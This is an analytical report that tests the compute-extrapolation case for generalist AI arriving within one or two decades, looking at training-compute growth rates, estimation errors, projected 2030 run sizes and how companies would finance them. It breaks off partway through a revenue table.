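# Extrapolating AI training compute to forecast when generalist AI will match human performance

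## The argument from compute to human-level AI, and the terms it uses

Compute-based forecasting is a way of estimating when artificial intelligence might match human ability. The forecaster extends the growth in the computing power (compute, for short) that developers use to train AI models, adds an allowance for better software, and estimates what the resulting systems could do. Compute is useful for this because anyone with the right data can estimate it for a model from 2012 and a model from 2026 and plot both on one chart, which is hard to do with intelligence. But the method needs several assumptions to link the arithmetic operations used in training to human-level work, and most disagreements about the method are about one of those assumptions.

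Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) give a compact version of the argument in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. The paper is mainly about risks and regulation, and its forecast takes up only four short paragraphs. Its 25 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning, the technique underlying current AI, in which layered networks are trained on examples. The authors report that investment in training state-of-the-art models has been tripling each year, and that technology companies have the cash to make the latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. AI chips have become 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Developers already use AI to help with programming, data collection and chip design, so progress in AI feeds further progress. The authors see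 no fundamental reason for this progress to stop at human level, and conclude that we must take seriously the possibility of generalist AI that outperforms people across many critical domains "within the current decade or the next".

That conclusion concerns only a possibility, to which Bengio and colleagues attach no probability. They say outright that they do not know how long the missing capabilities will take to develop. Their window, written in 2024, runs to the end of the 2030s, so arrival in 2027 or 2039 would fit it equally well, and no arrival at all would not strictly refute the claim. This is enough for their policy argument, which is that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They propose rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows, and such rules are justified if the chance is too large to ignore.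 Forecasting a date or a probability would require a good deal more than the paper provides.

The wording also changed between versions. The first preprint of *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, October 2023) called the rate of improvement "already staggering" and said companies could "soon" scale up their training runs by 100 to 1,000 times. It gave none of the three annual rates. A revised preprint (Bengio and colleagues, 2023) removed "soon" and added chip design to the list of jobs in which AI helps to improve AI. The *Science* version removed "staggering", added an admission that nobody knows for certain how AI will unfold, and included the annual rates as support for a conclusion that the preprints had already published without them.

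### The terms

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP per second measure a chip's speed. A training run is the continuous computation that produces one AI model, and training compute is the total number of FLOP it uses. These totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten, so 5e26 FLOP means 5 followed by 26 zeros. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review chaired by Bengio, says the largest runs had probably passed 1e26 FLOP by 2025.

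Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, according to *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. At that speed, one H100 would take about 16,000 years to complete a training run of 5e26 FLOP. A hundred thousand H100s working at 35% of peak speed would take about five and a half months.

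Frontier models are the few most capable or most compute-intensive models of their time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, their training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

Pretraining is the stage of training in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data, mostly text in the case of language models. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Loss measures how badly the model predicts data it has not seen. If a model always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four, its loss would be the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and its perplexity would be 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A lower loss means better prediction,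 but not necessarily more useful ability.

In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The score may reflect human preferences or something a computer can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. This stage has become a substantial part of model development. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, describes training MAI-Thinking-1 with pretraining followed by many thousands of reinforcement-learning steps. The spending data behind the 2024 *Science* paper stop in 2022, before reinforcement learning on this scale, so a trend line from those years to the present combines somewhat different kinds of training.

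Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. It mattered little for forecasts until the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer and do better on hard mathematics and science questions when they have more compute for those steps. A model's ability therefore depends partly on how much compute it uses per answer, which training compute alone does not capture.

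Generalist AI means a single system that can do cognitive work across many domains, unlike one built for a single task such as chess. Texts differ on how well it must perform. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues describe companies as racing to match or exceed people in *most* cognitive work, but their own forecast is about *many critical* domains, which is a lower bar. They never define "critical", although elsewhere in the paper they apply the word to hacking, social manipulation and strategic planning. The safety report sets a higher bar for artificial general intelligence, which must equal or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A forecaster could therefore give a different date for each threshold based on the same evidence.

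### Three rates and their product

The *Science* paper lists its annual rates without multiplying them. If a developer spends three times as much as the year before, and each dollar pays for 1.4 times as much computation, the training run uses 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 times as many FLOP. If better algorithms also make each FLOP as effective as 2.5 FLOP were the year before, the combined increase is 4.2 × 2.5 = 10.5 times, or about one order of magnitude a year. Forecasters call the quantity that grows at this rate effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance.

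Each rate comes from a separate study, and each study measured something narrower than the paper's wording suggests. The spending figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), the chip figure from the hardware study above, and the algorithm figure from Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022).

| Component | Factor per year | Range in the study | What the study measured |
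|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per run | 3 | 2.3 to 3.6 | Compute cost of the final training run, 124 systems, 2009 to 2022 |
| Compute per dollar | 1.4 | 1.3 to 1.5 | Price and 32-bit speed of chips common in machine learning |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 | Compute needed to classify images in ImageNet, a standard picture collection |

The ranges are 90% intervals, except for algorithms, where the range is a 95% interval. The algorithm estimate, in the last row, is the weakest. Its 2.5 comes from the finding that compute requirements halve every nine months, but the interval for that halving time runs from 4 to 25 months, and the finding is about image classification, which is quite different from generalist AI. With the growth rates of spending and chips held fixed, the two ends of the algorithm range give overall growth of 6x or 34x a year.

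The yearly tripling of training costs describes all 124 systems, but Bengio, Hinton and colleagues apply it to state-of-the-art models. For the large-scale systems in the same study, Epoch AI found growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, about 1.6x, partly because a few early runs such as AlphaGo Zero were exceptionally big. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), published the same month as the *Science* paper, put growth for the most compute-intensive models at 2.4x a year since 2016. Replacing the tripling with these figures would cut the combined growth from 10.5x a year to 5.6x and 8.4x, respectively. Later data are more favorable to the paper. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were rising 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x.

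Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, in its June 2024 version, directly estimated that compute grew 4 to 5x a year, a range that includes the 4.2 figure. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the 2023 cost study calculated its dollar figures by dividing estimated training compute by the price-performance of chips. Multiplying by price-performance again mostly recovers the original compute estimates.

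Differences in the yearly growth rate compound quickly. If a training run uses 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025 and training compute grows 4.2x a year, a run at the start of 2030, four and a half years later, will use about 640 times as much, or 3e29 FLOP. Algorithms improving at 2.5x a year contribute another factor of about 60, so effective compute rises roughly 40,000-fold. If the combined rate were 5.6x a year rather than 10.5x, the rise would be about 2,300-fold.

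The claim about cash puts an upper limit on training spending but doesn't establish how fast spending will grow. It compares the $113.8 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, held at the end of 2022 with the cost of training GPT-4. The paper estimates that cost at $50 million and also cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it was more than $100 million. Spending that triples every year grows a hundredfold in 4.2 years and a thousandfold in 6.3. So even if companies could spend all of that cash on training, it would sustain the trend only until about 2030, and growth through most of the following decade would need another source of money.

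### The chain of steps

Getting from these figures to generalist AI that outperforms people takes seven steps. Each can fail.

1. The trend is real. Training compute has grown at roughly the stated pace. Most leading developers disclose little about how they build their models, so outsiders estimate the totals, and errors could build up unnoticed.
2. Companies can pay for it. The safety report puts the compute for a current frontier run at around $500 million and for the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue disappoints, companies may cut back.
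3. Suppliers can build it. Larger runs need chips, electricity, data centres and training data, and money cannot always produce these on schedule.
4. Algorithms add to it. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet it scores higher on a range of tests. If such gains dried up, growth would fall back from 10.5x a year to 4.2x.
5. More compute brings more ability. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate loss to compute, model size or amount of data, support half of this. The other half, from loss to ability, is looser, because some skills improve smoothly and others appear in a jump.
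6. Enough ability amounts to human level. Somebody has to decide which people, which tasks and what rate of error count, and a system can do very well on tests while being less useful in actual work.
7. Automation speeds it all up. As AI takes over more of the research that improves AI, progress may accelerate. It may also run into things that stay slow, such as large experiments that take months to give a result.

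The forecast depends on some steps in the argument more than others. If algorithms stopped improving, or AI turned out to help little with research, the forecast would still hold, but with later dates. Very little of it would hold if more compute stopped making AI more capable.

If the five steps other than better algorithms and automated research each have an 80% chance of holding, and are independent, the chance that all five hold is 33%. This calculation is a useful corrective to a story in which every step sounds plausible, but 33% would not be the right figure to use as it stands, because the steps are not independent. Able models earn revenue that pays for larger training runs, and disappointing models would hurt financing. Human-level AI could also arrive by a route outside the chain, such as an algorithm that needs no larger run.

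The most direct evidence linking compute to ability is what successive models could do. In the first preprint, Bengio and colleagues recalled that GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten in 2019. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so the test can barely measure further gains. Training compute rose enormously between the two models, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from those of other changes, including better algorithms, more reinforcement learning and more compute spent on each answer.

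The 2024 paper gives weaker support for the claim that nothing special happens at human level. Its examples are systems that play strategy games or predict protein structures. These systems show that AI can exceed human performance on a given task, but developers built each one for a single task, so they provide little evidence about when one system will surpass people across many.

In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The scenarios correspond fairly well to different links in the argument failing or holding. Progress stalls if larger runs bring diminishing returns or investment drops sharply. It slows if hardware, energy and data become hard to obtain and reasoning models generalise less well than hoped. It continues at its recent pace if compute and data keep growing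 and new algorithms overcome present limits. It accelerates if AI also contributes heavily to its own development, in which case AI systems match or surpass people in cognitive tasks by 2030. Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and assign no probabilities.

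## Measuring the growth of training compute

Epoch AI found that frontier training compute grows fivefold each year by fitting a line through outside estimates of the compute used to train each model. This growth rate can be wrong if the estimates are wrong or if the line is fitted to the wrong set of models.

### Estimating a single run

An outsider who knows a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on can estimate its training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each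 token, and for these the formula includes only the active ones.

The alternative is to estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach, is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

The two calculations can be compared for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, because Meta disclosed the inputs to both. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 = 3.8e25 FLOP, matching the figure in Epoch AI's database. According to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, Meta used 16,384 H100s. The company reported about 30.8 million chip-hours, equal to 78 days on all those chips, and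 utilisation of around 40%. Multiplying 16,384 chips by 9.9e14 FLOP per second, 0.40 and 6.8 million seconds gives 4.4e25 FLOP. The two results differ by about 16%, which hardly matters on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude.

Training compute is harder to estimate for most frontier models. For GPT-4, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that put the run at around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At their peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second each, those chips would have performed about 6.4e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP therefore implies utilisation of about a third, which is plausible, but this check depends on the leaked data being accurate.

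If a developer discloses too little for either calculation, Epoch AI sometimes infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. This is reasonable for filling gaps in a database but unsuitable for forecasting, because it assumes a relation between compute and ability that the forecaster has yet to establish. It will also overestimate the compute of any model that scored well because of better algorithms.

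### Which models count

In 2024, Epoch AI tested a range of definitions using data through May of that year. A "notable" model has more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or significant use. The "ten largest" models are those that ranked in the top ten by training compute at release. The table adds two newer results, one for all notable models and one for frontier language models, now defined as the top five by training compute at release.

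| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| All notable models, newer data | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7x | 4.3x to 5.2x |
| Ten largest | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Ten largest, with AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x |
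| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5x | 4x to 6x |

Epoch AI's headline figure for growth in training compute is 4.4x a year across all notable models since 2010. Its regression on 428 models gives 4.7x, but the difference is minor because 4.4x falls within the regression's uncertainty interval. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown about 10,000-fold along this trend since 2020.

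The choice of start year matters because frontier growth slowed around 2018. Epoch AI is not confident about the cause, but suggests that early experiments were small relative to the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly until runs passed about 1e22 FLOP and began to need large dedicated clusters. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems from 2017 that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them raises the starting level and cuts later growth from 4.2x to 3.3x.

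The 9.5x figure for language models is the one most likely to mislead. Language models started far below the largest AI systems in training compute and caught up around 2020, after which their growth slowed to about 5x a year. Extrapolating the faster rate for 4.5 years would predict 18 times as much compute as extrapolating 5x, even though the catch-up behind the faster rate has ended.

Growth estimates that track only the largest model to date, as OpenAI's 2018 trend did, depend on the day of measurement. In early February 2025, the largest model in Epoch AI's data was still Google's Gemini Ultra, then 14 months old, and training compute had grown 2.9x a year since GPT-3 (3.1e23 FLOP, May 2020). Later that month xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI identifies as the first model above 1e26 FLOP, and the same calculation gave 4.4x a year. Estimates based on a single company's flagship models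 are even noisier because they use so few models. Training compute for OpenAI's five main GPT models up to May 2024 grew 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4x to 63x.

The compute used by a typical model is a poor guide to the compute used by the largest. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) finds that the median notable model in its sample used 48 times as much compute in 2024 as in 2023, but only 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2024. Such swings can result from changes in which models enter the sample. For a forecast about the most capable systems, the five or ten largest models are the best choice, since they track the frontier without depending on a single release.

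### Reinforcement learning and unfinished experiments

The trend also depends on which parts of training count. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 and said that it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as for Grok 3 (Palazzolo, *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*). Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.5e26 FLOP in total for Grok 3 and 5e26 for Grok 4. If both models used the same amount of pretraining compute, reinforcement learning took about 0.17e26 FLOP for Grok 3 and 1.7e26 for Grok 4, or a third of the newer model's total. All of the 43% growth in total compute would then have come from reinforcement learning.

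Leaving out reinforcement learning would make recent growth look slower. Including it is better for a forecast of ability because it improves models, but it makes the compute estimates less certain. The figure of 6 FLOP per parameter per token doesn't apply to all of the work, because a model uses only about 2 when generating an attempt, and developers may discard many attempts without training on them. Chips also run further below their peak speed when a model generates one token at a time. A month of reinforcement learning can therefore add much less to the FLOP total than a month of pretraining on the same chips.

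All of these figures count only the final training run and leave out experiments. As Epoch AI explains, this is how GPT-5 could use less training compute than GPT-4.5 even though OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The total compute used to develop each model can grow quickly even while growth in final runs slows.

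### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute of the ten largest models since 2018. The number of chips per run grew 1.69x a year (1.5x to 1.91x), the length of runs 1.53x (1.37x to 1.71x) and the speed of each chip 1.41x (1.36x to 1.48x). The ranges in parentheses span the 10th to 90th percentiles. On a logarithmic scale, where the shares add up, about 40% of the growth came from using more chips, a third from longer runs and the rest from faster chips.

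Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI found when it measured the compute of these models directly. The figures differ because some data is missing. A model may have a known chip count but no known training duration, so each rate comes from a somewhat different group of models. For models with all three inputs, the product grew 4.3x a year. Utilisation may also have contributed a little, growing 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had figures for it.

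The breakdown is useful because each part can change separately. Among frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI finds somewhat slower growth in run length, at 1.4x a year. Runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer that waits too long to finish misses out on newer chips and algorithms. Once run length stops growing, training compute can keep growing at the same rate only if the number or speed of chips grows faster.

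The *Science* paper's rates for spending and chips implied growth of 4.2x a year. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) uses lower rates, 2.6x for spending and 1.35x for FLOP per dollar, which together give 3.5x a year. That is below Epoch AI's interval for frontier language models and is a sensible low case.

### The largest run as of late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest published estimate of training compute. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, puts it at nearly 1e27 operations, more than 50 million times the 1.8e19 it gives for GPT-1. That ratio implies a total of at least 9e26.

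The article calls its numbers estimates. Its totals for GPT-1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 exactly match those in Epoch AI's database, which suggests a common source for at least the older models. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

Public information about the hardware allows a rough check of the published estimate. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, Nvidia's chief executive put the number at just over 100,000 Blackwell chips, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a duration of 90 to 120 days. A Blackwell chip of this type peaks at about 2.5e15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 35% to 40% utilisation, the run would have used between 6.8e26 and 1.0e27 FLOP. The published estimate is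 at the upper end of that range. This is decent support for the order of magnitude, but it isn't independent proof, since the estimate may rest on the same chip count.

Compared with the leaked figures for GPT-4, OpenAI's largest known training run used about four times as many chips, each about eight times as fast, for a similar length of time. The growth in compute therefore came mainly from better chips, unlike the general pattern since 2018. Compute grew about 3x a year between the two models.

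This is slower than the trend. If compute had grown 4x a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached 1e27 FLOP around the start of 2026, or in December 2025 at 5x a year. GPT-6 Astra arrived eight or nine months later. Growth may have slowed, or a larger run may be missing from the public estimates. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), Grok 5 was in training in May 2026 at Colossus II, a data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI now estimates that the site has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site ran for 90 days at 35% utilisation, it would perform about 4e27 FLOP, well above the trend. But SpaceX also rents out capacity there to Anthropic, and outsiders don't know how much of the site Grok 5 used.

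### What secrecy does to the slope

The newest models influence a forecast the most, but their compute estimates are the least reliable. Companies disclose little about training compute, and what they do disclose often comes out by chance. Willison (2025) quotes a note by the business-school professor Ethan Mollick, who wrote that Anthropic contacted him after he published an article about Claude 3.7 and Grok 3 and told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model. That rules out a very large run, but the true figure could still be two or even three times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3e25 FLOP.

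The estimate that Grok 4's training took 5e26 FLOP may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train the model, and warns that both figures rest largely on public statements from xAI that are often vague. At full 16-bit speed, that many chip-hours would yield 8.8e26 FLOP, so a total of 5e26 requires 57% utilisation, compared with about 40% for Llama. xAI may have done part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is twice as fast. If it did not, and utilisation was 35% to 40%, the same chip-hours give only 3.1e26 to 3.5e26 FLOP.

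How much such an error matters depends on how the forecaster draws the line. With an ordinary least-squares fit to the logarithm of compute, an error *e* in the estimate for a model released at time *t* changes the slope by

*e* × (*t* − *t̄*) / Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²

where *t̄* is the average release date and the sum runs over all models. Points at the ends of the period have the most leverage. Take 30 models spread evenly over six years, with true growth of 5x a year. If the estimate for the newest model is twice the true value, an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude, the fitted growth rises only to 5.1x. But if the estimates for the five newest models are all too high by a factor of two, it rises to 5.5x, and the extra slope alone makes a projection 4.5 years ahead about 50% too large.

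Errors shared across models are the main worry, and secrecy about training details makes them likely. A wrong assumption about utilisation or reinforcement learning would affect every recent estimate that uses it, and adding more models to the dataset would not average out the error. Epoch AI's regression for notable models explicitly assumes unbiased estimates, so its interval of 4.3x to 5.2x does not account for this kind of error.

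A growth rate calculated from two models is much more sensitive to an error in one compute estimate than a rate from a regression. For example, compute grew 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, but halving the Grok 4 estimate would reduce that to 3.7x.

### From mid-2025 to the start of 2030

The running example starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 in mid-2025 and projects training compute four and a half years ahead. The projected value is 5e26 × *g*^4.5 FLOP, where *g* is the annual growth factor.

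| Growth per year | Increase over 4.5 years | Largest run at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5x (spending method) | 280-fold | 1.4e29 FLOP |
| 4x | 512-fold | 2.6e29 FLOP |
| 5x | 1,400-fold | 7e29 FLOP |
| 6x | 3,200-fold | 1.6e30 FLOP |

The central range is 2.6e29 to 7e29 FLOP. Its ends correspond to the lower bound and central value of Epoch AI's growth estimate for frontier language models, which leaves some room for growth slower than the central value. The 6x case is the upper bound of the same estimate, but growth would have to accelerate sharply from the past year's pace to reach it.

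An error in the starting point changes every projection by the same proportion. If Grok 4 used only 3.3e26 FLOP, every figure in the last column falls by a third. Starting instead from GPT-6 Astra, at 1e27 FLOP in September 2026, lowers the projections more. Growth of 4x or 5x a year from there gives about 1e29 or 2e29 FLOP at the start of 2030.

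## Checking whether companies can pay for larger runs

A training run of 2.6e29 to 7e29 FLOP will happen at the start of 2030 only if somebody pays for it. Its cost can mean either the cost of using chips for a few months or the cost of buying the chips and the buildings that house them. The second is usually at least ten times the first.

### The cost of a run and the price of the equipment

Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million in hardware and energy, while the hardware itself cost $800 million to acquire. The smaller figure charges the run only for the value that the chips lost while it lasted:

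hardware cost of the run ≈ value of the chips at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32

The 0.32 reflects how fast old chips lose value as better ones come out, which the study sets at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A 100-day run on new chips therefore costs about 9% of their purchase price. For GPT-4 the share was about 5%, because its chips had already lost value after some time on the market.

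Neither figure includes every cost. Estimates of run costs based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average. With experiments and failed attempts included, developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined most closely, research staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost and energy 2% to 6%. Altman's statement that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million is compatible with the $40 million estimate because he was describing the whole development process.

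To judge whether a model can earn back its cost, it is better to count the cost of using the chips for the training run than their purchase price, because the chips go on to other work afterwards. The purchase price affects whether a company can raise the money, since most of it is due before the equipment earns anything. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Renting only partly solves this problem, because a lease can last much longer than a training run, which takes only a few months. Anthropic committed to a five-year lease to obtain more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

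### Testing the claim about cash reserves

Bengio and colleagues based their scale-up of 100 to 1,000 times on Alphabet's $113.8 billion of cash and short-term securities. A company scaling up must acquire the equipment, and this money would cover GPT-4's $800 million hardware bill only about 142 times, which is enough for the bottom of the range but far short of the top. A factor of 1,000 appears affordable only when counting the cost of use or development alone, since the same money would pay for GPT-4 about 2,300 times at $50 million or 1,100 times at $100 million.

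If spending tripled every year from the paper's publication in May 2024, it would reach a limit of 100 times its starting level in mid-2028, or a limit of 1,000 times in autumn 2030. At 3.5x a year, Epoch AI's current estimate of cost growth, it would reach those limits in early 2028 and late 2029.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is 3.6 times Alphabet's 2022 cash, and most of the money came from current earnings rather than cash reserves. OpenAI, which started with no such reserve, raised money from investors. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September 2026, more than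 Alphabet's reserve in 2022. So the claim that money was available has held up well so far, but cash reserves were a poor measure of how much was available.

### Pricing the running example

The 2026 safety report's figure of around $500 million for the 5e26 FLOP run in mid-2025 seems about right, judging by OpenAI's spending. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. That year, its capacity grew from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million. The spending comes to roughly $1.70 to $2 per H100-hour, depending on how steadily capacity grew. At that price, the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would cost $430 million to $500 million.

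Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to show that the cost of the most expensive run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Multiplying the $40 million estimate by ten gives $400 million, which is close enough.

If costs rise 3.5x a year from $0.5 billion, they will reach $140 billion by the start of 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that training costs will grow 2 to 3x a year. It puts the cost of developing a model in 2030 at "billions of dollars" and the price of the cluster, the linked chips used to train it, at about $200 billion. The accompanying summary, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, gives a more cautious figure of over $100 billion for such clusters.

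The $140 billion figure is the cost of a training run and the $200 billion figure is the price of equipment, so they can't be compared directly. A 100-day run costing $140 billion would need equipment worth about $1.6 trillion, eight times the price of the cluster in *AI in 2030*. Using that $200 billion cluster for 100 days would cost about $18 billion.

Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the run. *AI in 2030* projects a run of about 1e29 FLOP, below this example's central range. The table estimates the cost of runs of different sizes by multiplying the starting cost by the increase in compute and dividing by the improvement in compute per dollar. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.49x a year, compute per dollar improves by a factor of 6 over four and a half years.

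| Largest run at the start of 2030 | Cost of the run | Price of equipment for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1e29 FLOP | $17 billion | $190 billion |
| 2.6e29 FLOP | $43 billion | $480 billion |
| 7e29 FLOP | $116 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| 8.4e29 FLOP (costs rising 3.5x a year) | $140 billion | $1.6 trillion |

If chip performance per dollar improved only 1.3x a year, the longer-run average that *AI in 2030* gives, the first three runs would each cost about 85% more.

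Cost growth of 3.5x a year may be too fast to extrapolate. If the current record in Poleg's data belongs to Grok 4, released in July 2025, costs have risen tenfold since GPT-4, or 2.7x a year. GPT-6 Astra suggests even slower growth. At the price per unit of compute derived above, running 100,000 Blackwell chips for 90 to 120 days would cost $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion. That is two to three times the cost of Grok 4, which came out fourteen months earlier, and only about 20 to 30 times the $50 million that Bengio and colleagues cite for GPT-4, so no actual run has tested even the lower end of their range.

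### Spending has outgrown cash flow

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The plans add up to as much as $740 billion, 1.8 times the 2025 total. As recently as July, FactSet (2026) expected just over $690 billion for these four companies and Oracle together.

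The five companies have also committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it is weak evidence of how much they will spend in any one year.

The big technology companies' capital spending is growing faster than the cash their businesses generate. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) puts their combined capital spending at about 65% of operating cash flow in 2025 and roughly 90% in 2026. In an Epoch AI analysis covered in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, spending grows about 70% a year and cash flow 23%. If those rates continued from the 2026 level, spending would be 1.2 times cash flow in 2027 and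 2.4 times in 2029.

Some companies' capital spending already exceeds the cash their operations bring in. The Next Web reports that free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, is negative at Alphabet and Meta. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $26.0 billion, while its capital spending was $44.2 billion. 24/7 Wall St. puts Amazon's long-term debt at $119.1 billion. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. Microsoft set up a $100 billion investment partnership whose $70 billion of debt stays off Microsoft's balance sheet. Further growth on this scale depends on how much lenders and shareholders will provide, which is harder to predict than a cash balance.

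For now, the cost of training runs can grow faster than total capital spending because each run takes a small share of it. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's final run would account for 2% to 3% of that. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 3x a year at OpenAI.

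But the two companies can't outgrow the rest of the industry forever. They probably used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, their share would reach about 80% within five years. After that, sustaining 4x growth would require total AI investment to more than double every year. Even if it only doubled each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $4 trillion in 2029, around 4% of the world's current economic output.

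### How much revenue the next runs would need

A developer could fund a huge run with investors' money, but they would want to see revenue that could eventually cover it. As a rough standard, suppose the largest run may cost up to 10% of a developer's annual revenue. This is generous, since GPT-6 Astra probably cost 2% to 3% of OpenAI's current annualised revenue.

The last two columns of the table show how fast each company's revenue would have to grow to meet this standard by the start of 2030. The calculations start from annualised revenue of $68 billion for Anthropic, which is four times its third-quarter revenue, and $50 billion for OpenAI, which it reached at the end of November.

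| Cost of the run | Revenue needed | Yearly growth, Anthropic | Yearly growth, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 billion | $170 billion | 1.3x | 1.5x |
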